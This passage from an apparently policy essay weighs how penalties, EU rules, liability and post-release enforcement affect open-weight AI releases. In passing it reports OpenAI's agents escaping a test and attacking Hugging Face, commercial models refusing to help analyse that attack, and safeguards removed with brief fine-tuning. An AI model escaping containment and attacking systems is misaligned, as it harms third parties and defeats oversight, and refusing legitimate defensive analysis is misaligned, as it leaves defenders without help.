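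The AISI figures cover only cyber tasks. Some of the evidence comes from internal tests without published results for each model, and the longer simulated attacks used only a few practice networks. But price is unlikely to deter many attackers. At advertised rates, one long attempt on a practice network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

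The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between developers that a Western regulator can and cannot reach, because OpenAI has published open weights and a Chinese developer can keep a model closed. A published model can also be hard to run. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommended at least 64 AI chips to run it, so a hospital could download the model but probably couldn't use it.

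### Commey's model of who is delayed

Daniel Commey models what society gains or loses when a developer withholds an AI system. The analysis does not include penalties, but a penalty that deters a release has the same effect as a decision to withhold.

In the model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute for the withheld model. They might steal it, copy it, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. Attackers find a substitute at the rate λ_S per year and defenders at the rate λ_D, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The discount rate, ρ, makes access today count for more than access later. The total value of a group's time with the capability is then

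A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

When a model is withheld, a group's discounted years of access increase with λ, the rate at which it gains access. Withholding therefore gives attackers an advantage over defenders whenever the attackers' rate (λ_S) is higher than the defenders' (λ_D). Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With a discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years for attackers.

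By the same numbers, a release would help defenders more than skilled attackers if the model is equally useful to both. After one year of withholding, 61 per cent of skilled attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would already have a substitute. If the model had been public from the start, everyone would have had it, so release would have raised the share with the model or a substitute by 39 percentage points among attackers and 50 among defenders.

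But release also helps people who would never have found a substitute, such as fraudsters with few skills, and copies cannot be recalled. These costs can make withholding better even when λ_S is larger than λ_D. Commey shows that faster substitution by attackers always strengthens the case for release, because withholding then prevents less harm. In a simplified version, release becomes better once λ_S exceeds

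ρθ / (1 − θ).

Here θ is the advantage of withholding the model if skilled attackers never found a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model from the start. If θ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.525, so release is better if attackers would otherwise wait less than about 1.9 years on average for a substitute. Withholding is always better if θ is 1 or more, and release is always better if θ is zero or less.

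The full model compares four policies. With Commey's baseline numbers, the best is to give selected defenders early access for about 1.7 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards is a close second, keeping them closed is third, and publishing them with minimal restrictions is worst.

Those numbers are assumptions, and Commey tested 2,048 other combinations. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent and keeping the model closed in 18 per cent. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model closed was best in 32 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D, and the AISI gap is not a measure of either, because attackers may get a model earlier by theft or take months to make use of a public one.

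Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack shows how withholding can hurt defenders. Its security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused to process the attackers' commands. The team finished the analysis with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers.

### Can penalties stop rivals from copying?

Followers can catch up partly by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. A state that wants the developers it regulates to keep their lead might try to punish distillation.

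Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, study a competitor that buys n tokens (small pieces of text) from the leading model at a price p₁ each. More tokens make its own model better, but each adds less than the one before. The chance of detection, d(n), rises with the number of tokens. A competitor that the regulator catches pays a penalty S and has to leave the market. If it would otherwise earn revenue R, its expected profit is

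R(1 − d(n)) − np₁ − S·d(n).

Sen and colleagues prove that some finite penalty stops distillation completely if the risk of detection, d(n), meets certain conditions. Even the smallest amount of copying carries some risk of detection, while the revenue from it is limited, so a large enough penalty S makes copying unprofitable. They also find that without the competitor, the leading developer can charge monopoly prices, which leaves users worse off.

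The penalty needed to prevent all copying can be very large even when it is finite. In one simplified case, it must be at least the size of the market times the leader's price, divided by the chance of detecting a single copied token. If the market is worth $1 billion at that price and the chance of detection is 1 per cent, the penalty must be at least $100 billion. A regulator that tolerated some copying could set a lower penalty, but the competitor would still learn something from the leader.

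The result is harder to apply when the competitor is abroad. Anthropic reports that such attacks use thousands of accounts and that the attackers adapt when it blocks them. Even if the company identifies suspicious accounts, proving who controlled them and what happened to the answers may require records in China. The proof also assumes that the regulator can collect S and expel the competitor. If an American regulator has a 5 per cent chance of collecting, it needs a penalty 20 times as large. If it cannot collect at all, it can only exclude the competitor from the American market, and a developer that earns its money elsewhere may accept that.

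The leader can respond without a regulator's help by selling a smaller, cheaper version of its own model to take the competitor's customers. Sen and colleagues find that this works if the smaller version is cheap enough to produce. It would probably work less well against a competitor that gives its model away, because the leader can't undercut a price of zero.

### What is a delay of a few months worth?

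If displacement is certain, a unilateral penalty can only delay a dangerous model, and the deterred developer may lose customers and income. Even a few months' delay can have some value. Suppose misuse of the model would cause $1.2 billion of harm a year, and a foreign developer will publish an equivalent in five months whether or not the first release is deterred. Deterring that release prevents $500 million of harm, so the penalty is worthwhile if honest users lose less than that by waiting.

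Displacement can later cancel the gain from deterrence. The deterred developer might have offered a closed, monitored model that kept many customers from switching to the foreign one. If their switching causes an extra $600 million of harm a year, it offsets the $500 million gain in ten months. Deterrence can also delay a foreign developer that depends on distillation, because that developer cannot copy a model that nobody outside the deterred company can use. Epoch and AISI measured their gaps from the release of a closed model, so those gaps may understate how long a competitor would take without one to copy.

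The delay helps more if defenders use it. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender with early access installs protection before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders need about five months on average, as in his baseline, a four-month delay gives them a 50 per cent chance and a seven-month delay gives them 63 per cent. If they need two years on average, a four-month delay gives them only 13 per cent. A penalty that only delays a model's release gives defenders no early access, so a regulator would want the developer to share the model with them during the delay.

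A lead of four months also limits how much a state can slow its own developers. A required test that takes one month leaves the leading developer ahead, but if the test takes six months, a developer that the state cannot regulate could release the more capable model first. The state would then have less influence over the most capable models than it had before it passed the rule.

Displacement matters much less for rules about a developer's own conduct. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, the harm came from how OpenAI ran those tests. If the threat of a penalty had led OpenAI to contain its agents properly, the attack would not have happened, even if a Chinese developer had an equally capable model. A state therefore has good reason to punish careless testing even when it cannot reach every developer.

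## Whether legal rules push developers towards open-weight release

Some laws excuse open models from duties that apply to closed ones, which gives a developer within a regulator's reach a reason to publish its weights. If the saving is large enough, a developer could respond to a rule meant to make AI safer by giving up control of its model.

### Lighter rules for open models

The EU AI Act requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers from both duties if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data because, as the European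 Commission's *Recital 104* explains, published weights don't necessarily reveal much about that data.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. A developer that openly releases such a model must still assess its risks, monitor it and report incidents. Monitoring is much harder once other people run the model, so for these models the Act discourages open release more than it encourages it.

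Developers of smaller models can qualify for the exemption, but only if they don't make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Suppose the documentation costs €1 million a year. The exemption might persuade a developer to release its model openly if it earns €500,000 a year from selling access, but not if it earns €10 million. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the licence may still reasonably restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

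Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists further exemptions, including Article 54(6), which excuses foreign developers of open models from appointing a representative in the EU unless the model has systemic risk. This exemption could make those developers harder to pursue, since European regulators struggled even to notify Clearview, which had no representative.

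California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Its $500 million revenue threshold may favour them slightly, because a developer that gives its model away earns less. This doesn't help a company like Meta, which earns its money from advertising.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to copy such a model's weights to a data centre in India, but not to publish them online. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so one company's open release could have loosened the controls on its competitors.

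There is no evidence of whether developers would have responded to the rule, because the government withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Even if the rule had stayed in place, a leading developer would hardly have given away its main product to avoid applying for a licence.

### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving the manufacturer was careless. *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) states that software counts as a product and companies supplying AI systems as manufacturers.

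The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would therefore normally not be liable under it. If a company builds a medical chatbot on that model and a defect in the model injures a patient, the patient can claim compensation from the company.

A release can be commercial even if the developer charges nothing. The directive covers free products that a business supplies as part of its work, and software supplied in exchange for personal data. If Meta or Alibaba publishes a model to attract customers to its other services, a court could well treat the release as commercial. A restrictive licence might also disqualify a model from the open-source exemption, because the directive describes open-source software as software that anyone may run, copy, change and distribute. A developer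 might argue that a file of weights resembles source code, which the directive does not treat as a product. Courts will probably have to settle these questions.

Publishing the weights could reduce or increase the liability of a developer that the directive does cover. A manufacturer is not normally liable for a defect that arises after it supplies the product, but it can be liable if it still controls the product, for instance because it can supply updates. A company that hosts a chatbot keeps this control. A company that has published its weights can offer a corrected version but can't ensure that every copy receives it, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. The directive excuses a manufacturer when installing a security update is beyond its control.

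However, the directive's definition of control also includes consenting to changes in the product, and an open licence gives that consent in advance. A victim could therefore argue that the original developer is liable for a version that somebody else made dangerous. The developer would answer that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the new version.

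Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used purely for work, and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. A power company that lost €1 billion in a cyberattack could not claim, nor could people who lost money to fraud. But someone injured during a blackout caused by the attack might be able to, and national law cannot cap the compensation. A disaster that injured thousands of people could cost a wealthy developer more than any fine under the AI Act.

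### How openness can increase legal exposure

A developer that hosts its model can notice a customer planning a fraud and close the account. If a victim sues anyway, the developer can show the court what it did. A developer that publishes the weights gives up the means of preventing the fraud and a good part of its defence.

A developer that releases its model's weights also loses control over how the output is labelled. Tse and colleagues explain that a company hosting its own model can add a watermark or other marker to everything the model produces, while users of a downloaded copy can leave the markers out or remove them. The AI Act's exemption for open-source AI systems does not cover the Act's transparency duties, which include marking artificial images and text. A developer that offers its own chatbot as well as the weights can mark the chatbot's output, but not the output of other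 people's copies.

The EU guidelines may also leave the original developer as the only company regulators can hold responsible for a model. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Gomes cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove a model's safeguards. Someone who removes safeguards this way therefore falls far below the threshold, although other laws may still forbid what they do with the model.

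### A model of the decision to open

Qiu and colleagues model how an openness rule affects a developer's decision to release. The developer supplies a general-purpose model, a specialist company adapts it (for hospitals, say), and the two share the revenue. The developer chooses a level of openness, ω, from 0 (not released) to 1 (every component public, with no restrictions). If ω is below a threshold, θ, set by the regulator, the model counts as closed and the developer pays a penalty, p. The penalty includes the ordinary cost of complying with the rules for closed models, so an exemption from paperwork has the same effect as an exemption from a fine.

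The developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p,

where the final p applies only to a closed model. The base model's performance is α₀, and α₁ is its performance after the specialist has adapted it. Revenue equals α₁. The developer's share of the revenue is δ, its reputational gain from openness is ε, and c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with both openness and performance.

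Openness makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve the model. The specialist's best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

If the developer keeps the model almost entirely closed, the specialist can barely improve it, so α₁ is about the same as α₀. The developer's payoff is then

(δ − c)α₀ − p.

If it opens the model just enough to reach the threshold, its payoff is

(εθ + (δ − c)(1 − θ))α₁ − α₀θ.

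The developer keeps the model closed when the penalty is low, because that earns more than opening it. A higher penalty leads the developer to release the model openly, or to withdraw it if open release would lose money.

The paper's Proposition 3 also says that the developer stays closed when the penalty p is below a boundary, but the text introducing the proposition says that the developer opens the model "below" the boundary curve. The two statements agree only if the threshold is on the vertical axis, so that "below" means a lower threshold rather than a lower penalty.

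The proposition's formula also wrongly uses the same α₁ for both choices, so it treats the closed model as having improvements that the specialist makes only to an open one. Comparing the two payoffs directly avoids this error.

Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.01 and θ is 0.5. The table compares a weak model with a strong one.

| Base performance, α₀ | Performance if opened, α₁ | Payoff if closed | Payoff if opened | Effect of a rising penalty |
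|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.049 − p | 0.034 | Developer opens the model once p exceeds about 0.015 |
| 1 | 1.186 | 0.49 − p | −0.150 | Developer withdraws the model once p exceeds 0.49 |

The weak developer loses little by releasing its model openly, because the specialist's improvements nearly triple the revenue. A small penalty is therefore enough to change its decision. The formula in Proposition 3 puts this developer's threshold at 0.106, about seven times the correct value.

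The strong developer's model already works well without the specialist. Opening it brings in about 0.36 in revenue and reputation but costs 0.5 in documentation and release alone. Any penalty up to 0.49 takes money from the developer without making the model more open, and a larger one takes the model off the market. With these numbers, no penalty would make a developer open a model whose base performance is above about 0.27.

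The example holds the revenue share fixed, whereas in the paper the two companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule. In one case from the paper, a penalty of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.6 make the developer open its model, and its share of the revenue from the part that stays closed rises from 53 to 97 per cent. Because the specialist then improves the model much more, the developer's payoff rises from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109. Holding the share fixed can therefore understate how willing a weak developer is to open its model.

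Qiu and colleagues mostly treat openness as beneficial, although they say that a regulator must also consider safety. In their analysis, a developer that opens its model complies with the rule. If the rule instead requires monitoring, the same developer may be escaping the rule, like the follower in the earlier example. In both cases, developers with weaker models respond first.

### Why developers publish their weights

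The paper compares its predictions with the models that companies have released, and finds that better models tend to be more closed. Its data has mistakes, such as listing Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 as closed when both companies had published the weights. Closed models were also sometimes only months ahead. DeepSeek's open V3 scored 87.2 per cent on a multiple-choice test in December 2024, while Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months earlier, scored 87.3 per cent. The general pattern fits the paper's predictions, but it appeared when companies faced no penalty for keeping their models closed.

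If legal duties pushed developers towards open-weight release, more developers should release their weights when the duties begin. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, the French company Mistral released its first model that September, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, all before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

OpenAI's gpt-oss fits the legal timetable better, since OpenAI published it on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began. But the company had announced in March that it planned to release an open model, and it released GPT-5, a closed model, two days after gpt-oss. Publishing gpt-oss did not excuse OpenAI from any duty that applied to GPT-5.

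Competition explains OpenAI's release of gpt-oss better than legal rules do. Shortly after DeepSeek published R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. gpt-oss also gave users little that they could not already get elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models performed about as well as gpt-oss in OpenAI's own tests of biological knowledge.

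Meta has changed its approach to open release twice. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company didn't make its money by selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. A year later he wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model, and in August it released an open one, Muse Glimmer.

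The law does not explain these changes well. Meta closed its main model a few months after SB 53 took effect, although that law applies to open and closed models alike. Meta released Muse Glimmer eight days after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, but the release did not exempt Muse Spark from the AI Act. Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models when Meta released Muse Glimmer, which suggests he didn't think American law already favoured them. When Meta was worried about European rules in 2024, it withheld open models from Europe.

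Mistral, which is based in France, has kept some models closed and published the weights of others. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research but required businesses to buy a licence. Under guidelines the Commission issued later, a research-only licence would not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Mistral seems to have cared more about selling licences than about the exemption, although it made this choice before the guidelines existed. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under a licence that lets businesses use it freely. A developer can still earn money from a free model by helping companies install and adapt it.

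Chinese developers have different commercial reasons for releasing open weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that a closed model gives a company only a temporary lead and that publishing helps attract talented people. Open weights also let foreign customers use a Chinese model without sending their data to China. Alibaba can earn money by hosting Qwen models in its cloud. It published many of them but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed.

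American export controls may also encourage Chinese developers to release their models openly, because a company that is short of chips can let users run the model on their own hardware. Qiu and colleagues find that higher operating costs lead some developers of weaker models to open them completely. If this explains part of China's openness, the legal pressure came from a restriction on hardware and involved no penalty for keeping a model closed.

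Developers' stated reasons for releasing model weights are weak evidence by themselves, since a company that did so to escape regulation would be unlikely to admit it. But developers have also kept models closed when the law offered exemptions for open release, and have openly released models that gained no exemption. The penalties so far have been too small to show what a weak developer would do if it faced a large one.

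### Should developers be liable for open releases?

Tort law, which lets people claim damages from whoever wrongfully harmed them, could make it more expensive to release a dangerous model even where no AI law forbids it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, and that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability.

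In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball argues against relying on tort law when a customer misuses a model. He compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because a phone can be used for almost anything, and he argues that this is even more true of AI. Courts often ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and a developer of human-level AI could foresee nearly everything that people do with intelligence.

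Ball thinks liability would especially burden developers of open models, even under a negligence rule. A closed developer can always take more precautions than an open one, so a victim can always point to a precaution the open developer didn't take. The open developer would then be liable however careful it was, which amounts to strict liability.

A negligence rule would not necessarily penalise open release. It requires only reasonable precautions, so a court could weigh the benefits of openness and ask only whether the developer tested the model properly before release. The risk of liability is greater in states where a victim can win by showing that a safer design was available, because a closed version of the same model is an obvious candidate.

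There is also a good argument for strict liability, which makes a developer consider expected harm when it decides whether to release a model at all. A developer that only has to meet a standard of care can ignore the harm that remains after it does so. A penalty most needs to influence the decision to release, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights.

The comparison with telephones is also imperfect because a phone company can disconnect a fraudster, but an open developer cannot disable a downloaded copy. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection from lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in the United States. Giving open developers the same protection without regulating them would treat them more favorably than phone companies.

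Ball's practical objections apply to closed models too. Victims tend to sue the company with the most money, even if another was more to blame. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If Manus harmed an American, Anthropic would be the easiest target. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. Only about half the money that defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85 per cent in the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

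Ball's objection would not protect developers from the consequences of their own accidents. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI should probably face liability if a model escaped from a test and started defrauding people. A similar accident happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

For misuse by customers, he proposes voluntary yearly audits of developers by government-licensed private bodies. A certified developer would be safe from tort claims over other people's misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Open models could have separate standards, which might focus on testing before release because monitoring afterwards is often impossible. The scheme would remove the problem of comparing open developers with closed ones, but victims would lose compensation if the certifier's standards were too weak.

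Gomes puts more of the responsibility on companies that deploy modified models and on platforms that host them. They can still change or remove a model after its developer has lost control of it. But he accepts that liability does little about people who misuse a model for non-commercial reasons. He also warns that restricting open models may push users towards providers that nobody monitors.

Liability can similarly affect which developers release open models. Suppose an open release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage for which the developer would be liable. A company as rich as Meta has an expected loss of $100 million and may keep the model closed. A start-up with $50 million can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is at most $500,000. A foreign developer that never comes to court expects to lose nothing. Tort law would then discourage open releases mainly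 by the companies that could afford to compensate the victims.

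## Enforcing the law after model weights are public

A start-up with little to lose may publish its model's weights even if the law forbids it. A court can still fine the company or punish its founders, which may deter other developers from doing the same. But the punishment does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. To reduce the model's use, the state has to act against the people and companies that store, sell or run it.

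### Where a state can still act

Developers usually upload weights to a hosting site, most often Hugging Face. According to Gomes, Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, and its users increasingly published adaptations of other people's models. Some users copy the weights to other sites, known as mirrors. Others fine-tune the model, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and publish the result under a new name. Cloud companies run popular open models on their own servers and charge for access. Some people download a copy and run it on a private machine.

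| Where the model is | Who the state can order or fine | What that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company, and sometimes its managers | Its next release, and the official download page |
| Hosting site | The company that runs the site | How easily people find the model |
| Mirrors | Their operators, if they are within reach | The number of copies on offer |
| Modified versions | Companies that publish or sell them, but rarely anonymous users | Which adaptations businesses offer |
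| Cloud providers | The provider | Access for people without powerful hardware |
| Private machines | The user, once investigators find them | One user's conduct |

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it approved, but within about a week someone posted them on an internet forum. Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, but the model kept circulating through BitTorrent, where users send each other pieces of a file, so no central site held it.

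Fining a developer for failing to complete a recall of public model weights would punish it for something it can't do. A regulator therefore has to base the fine on a rule the developer broke before or during the release.

Once weights are public, cloud providers are more useful to a regulator than the developer is, because they have much of the control that the developer gave up. Nobody has that control when a model runs on a private machine. Gomes points to Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. The state then has to rely on ordinary criminal investigation. A law can still forbid possession, as the British government proposed in 2025 for AI tools designed to make sexual images of children, but the police have to find the computer before they can enforce it.

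Orders against hosts and cloud providers can also make it safer to fine developers heavily. In the earlier example of ten violators, a higher fine made three developers comply and two release their models. Total harm rose because each release caused $500 million of harm, compared with $200 million for a violation with a closed model. If enforcement after release cut the harm from each release to $250 million, the two releases would add only $100 million of harm, while the three developers that chose to comply would still avoid $540 million. It is uncertain how much such enforcement can reduce harm from AI, but governments have tried it with other software.

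### PGP and the export of encryption

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. American law at the time treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it without a licence could bring ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him.

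The investigation did not stop PGP. Programmers in several countries had already helped produce a second version, which they released outside the United States in September 1992. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. The investigation may have discouraged other programmers from publishing encryption software, but nobody can count the programs they withheld.

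The same export rules worked much better on companies with products to sell. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold customers abroad a version with deliberately weak encryption. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break one message encrypted with it. Foreigners could get strong encryption free from PGP but not from Netscape.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 to challenge government rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court ruled for him by two to one in May 1999. It held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it, because officials could refuse a licence without firm limits or prompt court review. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case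 with more judges. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

An AI developer could argue that its weights are speech too. The argument is weaker than Bernstein's because programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody can read billions of weights that way. Bernstein's case also concerned a requirement to get permission before publishing. A fine for releasing an untested model leaves the developer to decide whether to release it, so a court might accept the fine even if it would strike down a licensing requirement.

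### Napster, Grokster and blocked websites

Napster, a music-sharing service launched in 1999, was easy to stop. The songs were on its users' computers, but people found them through an index on Napster's own servers. After courts ordered it to keep out copyrighted songs, Napster went offline in July 2001.

Many users moved to programs with no central index, including Grokster, whose developer could not switch off installed copies. In 2005 the US Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously that a company can be liable for its users' infringement if it distributes software to promote that infringement. The evidence against Grokster and a second company included their efforts to attract former Napster users. Grokster closed that November and agreed to a $50 million judgment, but the installed software still worked.

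The ruling would apply to a developer that advertised an open model as a tool for fraud, but it would be of little use against one that published a general-purpose model without encouraging misuse.

Economists have measured the effect of a state acting against the sites instead. In January 2012 American authorities shut down Megaupload, a popular site for storing and sharing files. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries and found that they rose more after the shutdown where a larger share of internet users had visited Megaupload. They estimated that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks.

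Danaher, Smith and Rahul Telang also studied three rounds of court orders that made British internet providers block piracy sites. They compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them, before and after each round.

| Date | Sites blocked | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | No increase in legal viewing, more visits to other piracy sites and VPNs |
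| October–November 2013 | 19 | 12% more use of paid streaming sites |
| November 2014 | 53 | 90% fewer visits to the blocked sites, 22% less piracy by affected users, 6% more visits to paid streaming sites |

When only one site was blocked, people moved to another, but when dozens were blocked, some decided that finding another was too much trouble. Those who gave up piracy, however, had a cheap and legal substitute in services like Netflix. Someone who wants a model for an illegal purpose may have no legal substitute, and so has more reason to keep looking. The film industry also helped to fund the research centre where Smith and Telang worked, although the finding that the first block failed was not what the industry wanted.

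The effects may not last either. After German authorities closed the streaming site kino.to in 2011, another team of economists found that its users' piracy fell by 30 per cent over four weeks, but new sites soon replaced it.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a closer parallel to a published model because its developers gave up the power to change it. It runs on Ethereum, a public record of cryptocurrency payments that thousands of computers maintain. Anyone can normally trace a payment there, but Tornado Cash hides the trail by pooling many people's deposits and letting each person withdraw the same amount to a new address. It consists of smart contracts, programs stored on the network that run automatically. In 2020 its developers made the main contracts impossible to alter or delete.

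On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash and said that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. The sanctions prohibited Americans from using it. Its main websites went down, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments connected with it.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used Ethereum's public records from January 2020 to December 2023 to see what changed. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72 per cent. The number of new addresses using the service also dropped and stayed low. The market value of TORN, a token that lets its holders vote on how to run the project, fell by 60 per cent within days.

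But the contracts still worked. Users rushed to withdraw money at first, but the pools grew again, and all except the one for the largest deposits came to hold more than before the sanctions. In March 2024 the analysis firm Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers, who were among the users the Treasury most wanted to stop, had gone back to Tornado Cash after American authorities seized another service they had been using.

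The sanctions applied mostly to Americans, so no one could have expected use to fall to zero. The researchers could not tell which users were American, so they measured cooperation with the sanctions rather than legal compliance.

Brownworth and colleagues also looked at the companies that help process Ethereum payments. Specialists called builders assemble payments into blocks, and 12 of them produced about 79 per cent of all blocks. Many builders kept including Tornado Cash payments after the sanctions. When a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders stopped, leaving two builders to produce more than half of the blocks with such payments. Validators choose between the builders' blocks and collect the fees. They earned lower fees on average from blocks with Tornado Cash payments, so the researchers concluded that the validators who accepted these blocks did so on principle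 and not for money. The timing suggests that the builders who stopped after the ruling had doubted whether the sanctions were lawful.

Those doubts proved reasonable when the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on 26 November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The statute lets the government block foreign property, but Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) reports that the court did not consider the contracts property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. The users who sued had challenged only the sanctions on the contracts that nobody could change, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). In March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list altogether.

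A state that wants to ban the use of published weights should therefore not assume that an older property law will be enough. Weights may be easier to treat as property than the contracts were, because a developer that licenses its model claims to own it. But a court could also find that the two are alike because anyone can copy both freely.

### Prosecuting the founders

Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* points out that the ruling largely left the Justice Department free to prosecute people. The department had charged two of Tornado Cash's three founders in August 2023. Police arrested Roman Storm in the United States but had not caught Roman Semenov by the time of Storm's trial. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced the third founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed.

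In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) reports that the jury could not agree on the two more serious charges, on money laundering and sanctions. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on both in October, which could bring up to 40 years in prison. He was then free on $2 million bail, waiting for the judge to decide whether the evidence supported his conviction (Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*).

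Prosecutors relied on more than Storm's code, although he says the government is punishing him for writing it. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says that he and his co-founders paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits while they knew that criminals were using it. Such evidence is easier to find against someone who fully controls a service. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, which handled its customers' money itself, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

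A developer that only publishes weights would be harder to convict in this way. A conviction would require either a law against the release itself or a developer that kept profiting from crimes it knew about. The threat of prosecution also depends on who is in office. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* quotes a Justice Department promise, made in a memo, not to pursue services like Tornado Cash for what their users did, yet prosecutors sought the retrial.

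### How published models differ

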